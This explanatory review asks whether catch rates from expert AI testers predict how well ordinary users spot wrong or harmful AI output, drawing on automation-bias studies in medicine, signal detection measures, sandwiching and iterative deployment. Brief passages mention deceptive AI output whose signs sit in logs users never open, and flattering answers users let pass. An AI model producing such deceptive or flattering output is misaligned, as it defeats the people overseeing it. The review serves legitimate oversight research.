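# Does oversight by expert testers predict oversight by ordinary users?

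## What is being compared, and how catching errors is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system produces and step in when it goes wrong. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked up, or a programmer reviews code that a chatbot wrote. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems because technical safeguards leave some risk (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*).

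A company can call its product safe because a human checks it, but the people who check it in tests are usually not the people who use it. Professional testers and subject experts do most of the checking before release, and afterwards the job falls to whoever uses the product. More broadly, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that tests before release do not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world, and that judging the risk requires looking at how different users deal with the system. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warned that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

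### Three groups and four differences

Three kinds of people might check a chatbot's answer about how much paracetamol to give a feverish child. A *trained evaluator* is someone practised in testing AI systems, such as a paid rater or a red-teamer (a person who attacks a system to find its faults). Evaluators know how chatbots tend to fail but may not know whether the dose is right. A *domain expert*, here a children's pharmacist, knows the dose but may never have tested an AI. An *ordinary user*, here the parent, uses the released product for their own purposes, with no training in testing it and often little knowledge of the subject. An *expert tester* is either an evaluator or a domain expert who takes part in a test before release. These terms describe roles, so a pharmacist who asks the same chatbot about a boundary dispute with a neighbour is an ordinary user.

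The groups thus differ in two separate ways, in their knowledge of the subject and in their knowledge of AI. Gaube and colleagues likewise list domain experts separately from people specifically trained to monitor AI systems.

A third difference is access to information. Testers may have reference answers, logs of what the system did, and an afternoon to spend on one case, while the parent sees only the finished answer. This matters a great deal for deception, because the sign that an output is deliberately misleading may be in a log that users never open. Sometimes the parent has information that testers lack, such as the child's weight and what the child swallowed at noon.

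The fourth difference is the motive to check. Evaluators are paid to find faults, whereas users want to finish a task, and checking slows them down. A flattering answer gives users even less reason to object. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting them took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) includes both access and motive among the conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs knowledge of the situation, fitting intentions, self-control and the power to change the outcome.

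Gaube and colleagues go further and define oversight as deliberate work that somebody has to assign, train people for and make part of an organisation. By that standard, the parent with the chatbot is not doing oversight, and neither are many of the people who check systems after release.

A study that replaces red-teamers with members of the public changes four things at once: the participants' knowledge, the outputs they see, the information they have and their pay. If the two groups' results differ, it is unclear which of these mattered. Giving both groups the same outputs, information and pay isolates the effect of knowledge, but the experiment no longer resembles ordinary use.

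### Following bad advice, missing silent faults, refusing good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. Researchers distinguish errors of *commission*, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of *omission*, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

Both forms appeared in early laboratory work on cockpit automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students who had only their instruments missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students obeyed 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters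 had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. Blind faith does not explain these errors well, because the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Overall, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for students without it.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found the same pair of errors in 120 medical students who prescribed drugs for invented patients. Each case contained one dangerous prescription. The students missed it 49.1% of the time with no alerts, 8.3% of the time with correct alerts, and 77.8% of the time when the alert system failed to warn them. When the system warned against a safe drug, students withheld that drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. They could consult a drug handbook throughout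 and were told to double-check the alerts against it.

The condition without alerts is needed to interpret the omission figure. Students who had no software to rely on missed nearly half of the dangerous prescriptions, so only the additional 29 percentage points count as automation bias. A test that reports how many AI errors people missed, without such a baseline, can't separate automation bias from lack of knowledge.

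Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, compared each participant's judgements with and without AI advice. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first without help and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The researchers counted automation bias only where wrong advice overturned a judgement that had been right the first time, which happened in about 7% of cases. This count leaves out cases in which wrong advice confirmed an expert's own mistake.

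People also reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting faked videos. When a person's first judgement conflicted with the AI's and the AI was right, the person adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own answer 80% of the time. Taken alone, the 80% figure overstates how well people catch the AI's errors, because they mostly kept their own answer whether or not the AI was right.

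### Catch rate, false alarm rate and what lies behind them

Measuring oversight takes two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that a person rejects, corrects or reports. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that the person wrongly rejects. To know which outputs are wrong, researchers often plant errors. In *EduPanel*, for example, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) showed twelve experienced teachers an AI's scores for teaching videos, after secretly shifting some of the scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The teachers knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had changed any scores. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores.

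Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that counts only caught errors rewards suspicion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI models as reviewers and attached longer and longer accounts of supposed checking to the same recommendations. The reviewers' catch rate stayed above 99% throughout, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

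Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers pick out faint signals, turns the two rates into two more telling quantities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI. The theory supposes that each output gives the checker some impression of wrongness. Sound outputs mostly give a weak impression and wrong ones a stronger one, but the two overlap, and the checker objects whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. *Discernment*, written d′, is the distance between the two sets of impressions. *Reluctance to object*, written c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them:

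d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share into the point on a bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that share of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell wrong outputs from sound ones. A positive c means the person tends to let outputs pass, and a negative c means they tend to object, though some authors, including Berger and colleagues, use the opposite sign. The formulas assume that the person's impressions of wrong and sound outputs follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true.

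An invented example shows why it is useful to separate discernment from threshold. Suppose an expert catches 80% of errors with 10% false alarms, and a user catches 40% with 5% false alarms. For the expert, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1, and c is about 0.2. For the user, z(0.4) is −0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.4 and c is about 0.95. If the user kept the same discernment (d′) but adopted the expert's threshold (c), z(catch rate) would be d′/2 − c, or about 0.48, which is a catch rate of 68%.

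| Invented example | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| User | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| User with the expert's c | 68% | 18% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

On this reading, 28 points of the 40-point gap between expert and user come from the user's reluctance to object, and 12 come from the user being worse at telling bad outputs from sound ones. Teaching the user the subject would do little to reduce the larger part. Making it easier to object might reduce it, but the user would then reject 18% of sound outputs instead of 5%.

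An expert who approved every second output without reading it, and judged the rest as well as before, would also score 40% and 5%. Calculated from those scores, discernment would be lower and reluctance to flag outputs greater, even though the expert's ability and threshold had not changed. A high c can therefore mean that someone noticed a problem and let it go, or that they never looked. Distinguishing these requires further evidence, such as how long people spent on each output or whether they opened the source.

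The formulas give the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so these experts were closer to the invented user than to the invented expert. In the disagreements that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected 80% of the wrong advice, the same catch rate as the invented expert, but they also rejected 66% of the right advice, which gives a d′ of only about 0.4.

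If a person catches all four planted errors in a small test, their catch rate is 100% and d′ has no finite value, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues adopt, adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors, so the rate becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. They also advise estimating d′ over several tasks, since a handful of errors gives little information about any one person.

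A high c is not always a fault. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule for the best threshold: object once the impression is β times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a sound one, where

β = (share of sound outputs / share of wrong outputs) × (stake in sound outputs / stake in wrong outputs)

and the stake is the difference it makes whether the person decides rightly or wrongly. The rarer the errors, the more reluctant a sensible checker will be. If half of all outputs were wrong, the invented user's c of 0.95 would be exactly right for someone who loses almost four times as much by a needless objection as by a missed error. That could describe a person planning a dinner party. It could hardly describe the parent with the paracetamol.

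### What it would mean for one group to predict another

The claim that expert tests predict ordinary oversight can mean three things. The *level* claim is that users will catch about the same share of errors as the experts did. The *ranking* claim is that systems whose errors were harder for experts to catch will also be harder for users, whatever the exact rates. The *ceiling* claim is that users will catch no larger a share of errors than the experts did. The catch rates below, for three systems A, B and C, are again invented.

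| | A | B | C | Level | Ranking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the test | 90% | 80% | 60% | | | |
| Users, case 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% | fails | holds | holds |
| Users, case 2 | 50% | 20% | 40% | fails | fails | holds |
| Users, case 3 | 95% | 88% | 75% | fails | holds | fails |

Case 3 could occur because users sometimes know things about their own lives or work that no tester could. Experts and users can also match closely on level but differ on ranking. If experts catch 71%, 70% and 69% of errors on the three systems and users catch 69%, 70% and 71%, the two groups differ by at most two points on each system, but the order is reversed.

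Which meaning of "predict" matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two versions of a product needs only the ranking, but anyone promising that people will catch nine errors in ten needs the level. The ceiling is useful mainly when experts catch few errors. If experts catch 30% of a system's errors and that is a true ceiling, users can't be relied on to catch the rest. If experts catch 95%, users might still catch 90% or 10%.

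Each claim also has to specify which measure it uses. Suppose a suspicious user rejects 85% of wrong outputs and 60% of sound ones. This user has a higher catch rate than the hypothetical expert, who catches 80% of wrong outputs, but is worse at telling wrong outputs from sound ones, with a d′ of about 0.8 against the expert's 2.1. For this pair, the expert's performance is an upper bound on discernment but not on catch rate.

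## Four views on whether expert tests carry over

AI companies, regulators and researchers hold four main views on whether expert tests predict how well ordinary users oversee AI. Some think the results carry over, but that users do less well than experts. Others think the only way to find out is to test users. An older school doubts that anyone, expert or not, can watch a reliable machine well. AI companies often add that some faults appear only in use, so they release systems gradually and monitor the results.

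### Experts mark the ceiling

To recognise a wrong answer, a person needs some independent idea of what a right one looks like. The parent with the paracetamol may be able to judge the answer only by how it reads, and a chatbot's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an essay whose byline also lists three AI tools, Stein describes automation bias in experts as "somewhat bounded" because experts keep the skills they need to detect errors. Lay users, Stein argues, often cannot judge how good an answer is. They may not notice an error, so they have no reason to start checking.

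If that is right, an error that gets past a pharmacist who is looking for it will get past most parents too. Expert results then set an upper limit on how well ordinary users will catch errors. They probably also show which errors are harder to catch, since an error that is subtle to an expert should be even subtler to someone who doesn't know the subject. This reasoning supports the usual practice of bringing in red-teamers and specialists before release, because they are the people most likely to find a fault while the company can still fix it.

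The ranking stays the same only if the discount is about the same for every system. Suppose experts catch 90% of system A's errors and 80% of system B's. If users catch half as many as experts on both, they catch 45% and 40%, and A stays ahead. But if users can spot many of B's errors with common sense alone, they might catch 70% as many as experts do on B, or 56%, which puts B ahead. Stein doesn't say how large the discount is, and offers the argument as a warning about users, not as a defence of expert testing.

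The same view of expertise underlies *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021 as a way to practise for a time when AI systems know more than any human who might check them. Researchers would pick a model with the potential to do a task better than one group of people but worse than another, so that it is sandwiched between them. The less capable group would train or judge the model with whatever help researchers could devise, and the more capable group would supply the standard for the result. For example, people who cannot code might try to get a programming model to perform as well as it would if software engineers trained it. The help might be a second AI that explains technical terms, or a way to split the problem among many people. The experts' judgements must stay out of the lay group's training process, because otherwise the experiment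 would show only that experts can supervise a model.

Sandwiching assumes that unaided lay people fall short and that the experts know the right answer, so no one can score higher than the experts. A parent who rejects a dose because of what the child took at noon is right, but would be scored as wrong if the pharmacist had approved the dose without knowing this. On moral questions, experts and lay people may disagree without either being mistaken, so there is no agreed standard to meet.

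Cotra's hopes for the method also drew doubt from one critic, who compared the lay group and the model to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but the critic argued that they usually do worse than an owner who knows both, and that centuries of practice have not solved this problem. The critic estimated an 80% chance that no general solution would come without major conceptual progress.

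### Users do a different task

Specialists in *human factors*, the study of how people and equipment work together, have reason to object to applying any discount to expert results, because users don't just do the experts' job less well. The parent has to write the question as well as judge the answer. If the parent leaves out the child's weight, the chatbot may give a dose that suits an average child of that age but not this child. A pharmacist who reviews answers to complete, well-written test questions never sees this error, so the pharmacist's catch rate contains no information about it.

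Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, call for medical chatbots to be safety-tested with "diverse, real users". In their experiment, members of the public did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone. They point out that in a clinic the doctor asks the questions, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. A chatbot's user has to decide what to mention and then choose among several suggestions, some of them wrong. Neither exam-style benchmarks nor AI models playing patients predicted how real people would fare. The study did not compare users with expert testers, so it leaves open whether a test with pharmacists or red-teamers would have predicted this better.

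Medical device makers already have to consider who will use their products. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) advises them on making devices safe for the "intended users, uses and use environments". *Human factors considerations*, guidance from the Digital Medicine Society, recommends that the final test use representative users under simulated real-world conditions. It also puts safe design and protective measures such as alarms ahead of instructions and training. On that principle, a maker who sees users repeat a mistake should try changing the device before changing the instructions or training.

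Experts can still supply the answer key for user tests, even if their own catch rate predicts nothing about users. In Bean and colleagues' study, three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the right course of action, and four others listed the conditions worth considering. Nobody could have scored the participants without those doctors.

A harder problem for this view is that user tests also differ from ordinary use. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 to imagine being ill, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. They suggest testing in more realistic conditions once chatbots do well on invented cases.

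### People watch reliable machines badly

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses operators in industrial plants and on flight decks, whose job had shrunk from running a machine to watching it. She noted that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore need an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

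Skills also fade with disuse. The first people to supervise automated plants had often run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack the skills the plants still needed. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, might require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that a company installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it is working. Where a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this monitoring "an impossible task".

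In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental work and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) draws on their review to point out that experts are also susceptible to automation bias, and that the bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify.

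Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, such as the scores US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Some restrict only fully automatic decisions, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an official sign off. Others let officials overrule the algorithm, or require that their oversight be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People do overrule algorithms, but typically in the wrong cases.

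Green thinks such policies can even do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and when things go wrong the blame falls on a front-line official instead of the agency's leaders. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) raises a similar doubt about current US rules, in which human review is becoming the default safeguard.

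Green would keep human oversight, but before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and win public approval. If officials would need to overrule an algorithm often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Taken strictly, this view brings back the level claim in a bleak form, in which experts and users may have similar catch rates because both are low. It also suggests why tests make oversight look better than it is. A tester who only looks for errors has no competing task, whereas people who review decisions every day have tight schedules and many cases to get through, as Green mentions in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

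Some of Bainbridge's points apply better to chatbots than others. The half-hour limit matters for someone who watches an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) through a long job, but hardly for a parent who reads one answer. The problem of checking a machine that does the job better than its checker affects both, and it grows as AI improves. Human factors researchers also disagree about how pessimistic to be about people. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to *Ironies of Automation*, defends the variability in how people work as indispensable and argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. A study that counts only missed errors would overlook the times when someone improvised and kept a system running.

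### Use finds what testers miss

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the case for learning from use. The company used to expect AI to leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, so it at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore releases systems step by step and studies how people use them, which it calls *iterative deployment*.

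OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) adds an example. During limited use inside the company, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour in advance.

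Simple arithmetic favours this approach when faults are rare. Suppose that a chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation out of 10,000. If 100 testers hold 20 conversations each, the chance that any of them meets the fault is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^2,000 ≈ 18%

After release, the fault will turn up about 100 times in a million conversations. Even if users notice and report only 1% of those cases, the chance of at least one report is about 63%. Users who check poorly can therefore find a fault that excellent expert testers never encountered. However, about 99 people will have received the bad answer without reporting it. The company also has to recognise the true report. If users complain about one in every 1,000 conversations that have no fault, that report will arrive among roughly 1,000 false ones.

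This calculation assumes that every user has the same small chance of reporting the fault. If the fault is pleasant, as flattery is, or leaves no trace in the answer, that chance may be close to zero, and adding users helps little. OpenAI's 2026 example also doesn't show that ordinary users notice much, because the model was in monitored use within the company. Release also exposes people to whatever the tests missed. OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and says it might limit them to trusted users or secure settings.

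### Where the views fit together and where they part

OpenAI lists outside red-teaming among its safety measures, so the same company can rely on both experts before release and experience afterwards. Tests with ordinary users could come in between. Green's demand for evidence also fits well with user testing, provided the participants resemble the officials who will do the job. Someone who doubts human monitoring can still accept gradual release if automatic monitors watch for faults, but has little reason to accept it if detecting faults depends entirely on users.

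Other combinations of views are contradictory. A company cannot estimate parents' catch rate from pharmacists' if it holds that parents do a different task, or count on experts to catch what users miss if it believes that expertise gives little protection against automation bias.

The four views part on five points:

- Does expertise protect people from wrong AI output? If knowledge exposes errors, experts should catch clearly more of them than lay people do. If Bainbridge and Green are right, the advantage should be small or should disappear when the system is usually correct.
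- Does the way people check in a test last into use? Even a test with the right people will mislead if they check less carefully once they are busy and no longer expect to find errors.
- Does the answer depend on the kind of failure? Knowing the right dose exposes a wrong one, but may be of little use against flattery, a deliberate deception or an AI agent's harmful action.
- Can help close the gap between lay people and experts? Sandwiching depends on it, while the critic with the contract example expects the gap to remain.
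- Do a few alert users protect the rest? Gradual release needs somebody to notice a fault and report it, and the company to act before many others come to harm.

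## Does experience protect clinicians from wrong AI advice?

The most direct evidence on whether expertise protects people from wrong AI output comes from medicine, where researchers can show junior and senior clinicians the same image with the same wrong suggestion and compare their answers with a reference diagnosis.

### Right suggestions, wrong suggestions and no suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

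When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The five very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the 11 moderately experienced and 19.8% for the 11 inexperienced ones. When the suggestion was right, the figures were 82.3%, 81.3% and 79.7%. The very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

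The radiologists read both sets of mammograms with AI suggestions, so these percentages don't show how often they would have judged the 12 mammograms correctly without advice.

In a Swedish study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 medical students, trainee GPs and GPs looked at 21 photographs of eardrums. They classified each as a normal ear, an acute infection, or fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs again in a different order, with made-up AI scores that favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

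With the AI scores, participants were right on 83% of the 18 photographs and 25% of the three, a gap of 58 percentage points. However, the three photographs were harder to begin with. Without any AI, participants had scored 67% on the 18 and 41% on the three. Wrong advice therefore cost them 16 points, right advice gained them another 16, and the remaining 26 points of the gap had nothing to do with AI. The same calculation for the least and most experienced groups gives a surprising result:

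| Percentage points | Medical students | Doctors with 11 or more years |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between right and wrong advice | 66 | 51 |
| Part due to harder photographs | 34 | 15 |
| Part gained from right advice | 14 | 16 |
| Part lost to wrong advice | 18 | 20 |

Experience narrowed the gap, but the senior doctors lost slightly more to wrong advice than the students did. They still did better (36% correct against 17%) because they knew more about the three difficult photographs before they saw the AI's advice. It is unclear whether the 12 mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues paired with wrong suggestions were also harder than the rest.

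Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that their most experienced doctors were not misled. They base this on an index. For all participants together, it matches the number of right answers given up after wrong advice divided by the number kept (174/148, or about 1.2). The index was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors. Students therefore gave up about 58% of their right answers and the most experienced doctors about 47%, so experience gave some protection, but far from complete protection. The most experienced doctors lost more points overall because they had more right answers to lose. On their own, they had got 56% of diagnoses right across the three photographs, compared with 35% for the students, who could have scored 33% by guessing.

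### When experience made a clear difference

Experience helped much more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read 20 scans twice, once with a commercial AI program and once without, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the program had marked a healthy spot as an aneurysm.

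Three radiologists at each level of experience rated these false alarms, giving 30 ratings per level. Without AI, the three groups did about equally well, rating the spot as certainly clear 19, 18 and 19 times out of 30, from least to most experienced. With the AI's marks, they did so 7, 14 and 19 times. The least experienced group, who were in their first year of neuroradiology, also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these healthy spots with the AI's marks, compared with 9 without them. The most experienced group, all certified neuroradiologists, recommended 6 with the marks and 8 without.

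Anyone who had tested this program only on the three neuroradiologists would have concluded that its false alarms did no harm. Three readers is a very small sample, and the false alarms might have swayed other neuroradiologists more. But the study illustrates how a test with specialists can miss a large effect on their junior colleagues.

The results for X-rays are weaker. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 40 qualified radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) and 54 radiography students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything abnormal. Participants first judged the images alone, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's verdict. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. When it was wrong, the students'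 accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%.

Students were also more likely to say that the AI's verdict had changed their minds (33% against 19%). That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy were not. Each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% used a mobile phone, on which even an experienced radiographer may miss a small fracture.

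Experience can also affect how far people move towards the AI's answer when that answer is a number. In their study of tumour-cell estimates, Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the AI as

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the expert's unaided estimate, "AI" is the AI's estimate and "final" is the expert's estimate after seeing it. A reliance of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that the expert adopted its number. For example, a pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. The average in the study was 0.51.

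Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands of experience, from under five years to over 15. With confidence held constant, reliance was about 0.06 lower in each higher band, so the top band was about 0.18 below the bottom one. In the example, a reliance of 0.32 instead of 0.5 would give a final estimate of 26.4% instead of 30%, which is closer to the pathologist's first estimate. But one common DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so both pathologists would now send the sample for it. If their first estimate was right, both would be wrong to do so, even though the more experienced pathologist's final estimate is more accurate. The estimate of reliance for beginners is uncertain, since only two of the 28 participants had less than five years' experience.

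### Better judgement or more suspicion?

In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced readers corrected 45.5% of the AI's wrong suggestions, while inexperienced readers corrected 19.8%. The difference was not due to experienced readers rejecting more advice of every kind. When the suggestion was right, they chose a different category 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.3% for inexperienced readers.

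If an error counts as caught only when the reader chose the correct category, discernment (d′) was about 0 for the inexperienced readers, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. The inexperienced readers corrected wrong suggestions no more often than they departed from right ones. These are minimum values, because a reader who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one is counted as missing the error.

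The neuroradiologists in Kim and colleagues' study also rejected advice selectively. They ignored the false alarms, yet found 97% of the real aneurysms with the AI's help, up from 94% without it. The beginners were the easiest to mislead, but they also gained the most, going from 69% to 100%. A hospital that kept the program away from beginners would therefore lose the program's main benefit.

Suspicion more plausibly explains the results of a small study of autism referrals. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians each read four children's records, two of them with software that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training made the right decision in four of six cases, and trainees in none of four. When it was right, the trained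 clinicians made the right decision in only nine of 16 cases, and the trainees in 11 of 16. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as useful scepticism that could become excessive.

Ten decisions are weak evidence, though. Even if training made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 14 chance that all four correct decisions came from trained clinicians. One record also still contained a sentence saying that the child had autism, which the researchers had meant to remove. The software wrongly suggested that this child did not have autism, so a careful reader could have found the right answer without any diagnostic skill.

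### How experience helps, and how it fails

To reject a wrong suggestion, a clinician needs their own answer, a way to check which answer is right, and enough confidence to overrule the system. Experience can help with all three, but an expert can still lack any of them.

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's may not be enough to protect them from wrong advice. Hedman and colleagues' participants had committed to their answers minutes earlier, and still gave up over half of their right answers after wrong advice. Kim and colleagues told the radiologists to look at the AI's marks first, but this did not sway the neuroradiologists. The quality of a person's own answer may therefore matter more than when they form it. The participants in the ear study had reason to doubt their answers. On a six-point scale, they rated their confidence at 3.2 for the three difficult photographs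 and 4.0 for the others.

An expert may also fail to form an answer when the AI flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten specialists in the British breast screening programme. On cancers that the AI had missed, the specialists' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

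An expert can disagree with a wrong mark, but a missing mark creates no visible conflict, so nothing prompts the expert to use what they know. Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that the program's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. Even the most experienced group read faster with AI, spending 118 seconds per scan instead of 154. The study included no scans in which the AI missed an aneurysm and marked nothing else, so the neuroradiologists' resistance to false alarms is weak evidence of how they would handle such scans.

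Earlier AI advice can also shape answers that people think are their own. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, taught 86 medical students to diagnose an invented disease using a simple rule based on which of two colours of cell was more common in a sample. Half of the students then classified 60 samples with a simulated AI that was always wrong about one type of sample. Afterwards, everyone classified new samples without help. The students who had used the AI still made more errors on that type than the other students did, although they knew the rule.

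Those students had no prior knowledge of the disease, so the result may not apply to specialists. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared the three months before with the three months after and had no control group, so a change in patients could also explain the decline.

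Long experience may have given less protection in the ear study than in the brain scan study partly because participants could not check what they needed to. The false alarms in the brain scans were mostly loops of healthy vessels, funnel-shaped starts of small branches, and the fine branches themselves. A neuroradiologist knows these look-alikes and can inspect the vessel from another angle. In the ear study, participants saw only still photographs, which don't show how well the eardrum moves. Doctors usually also need to know this to tell whether there is fluid behind it.

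Sánchez points out another reason that chatbot advice is harder to verify. A reader can quickly check a marked spot on an image, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76%, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Access may have helped so little because doctors could not tell when the model's answers were better than their own, but the trial did not test this explanation.

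Training in how to evaluate AI output does not fully protect doctors from wrong advice either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Half received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, and all the doctors could use other sources. Those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

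These doctors knew medicine and had some knowledge of AI, which is more than most trained evaluators or domain experts bring to a test. But as Sánchez notes, every doctor in the trial had taken the course. The trial therefore shows that training did not fully protect them from wrong AI advice, but it does not show whether they would have done worse without it.

In Rosbach and colleagues' study, people who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who were more confident after seeing its estimate relied on it more. Agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, or they may have been confident because they trusted it; the data don't show which. Time pressure increased average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. It did not increase how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement, but when this happened, the final estimates were off by 28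 percentage points instead of 19.

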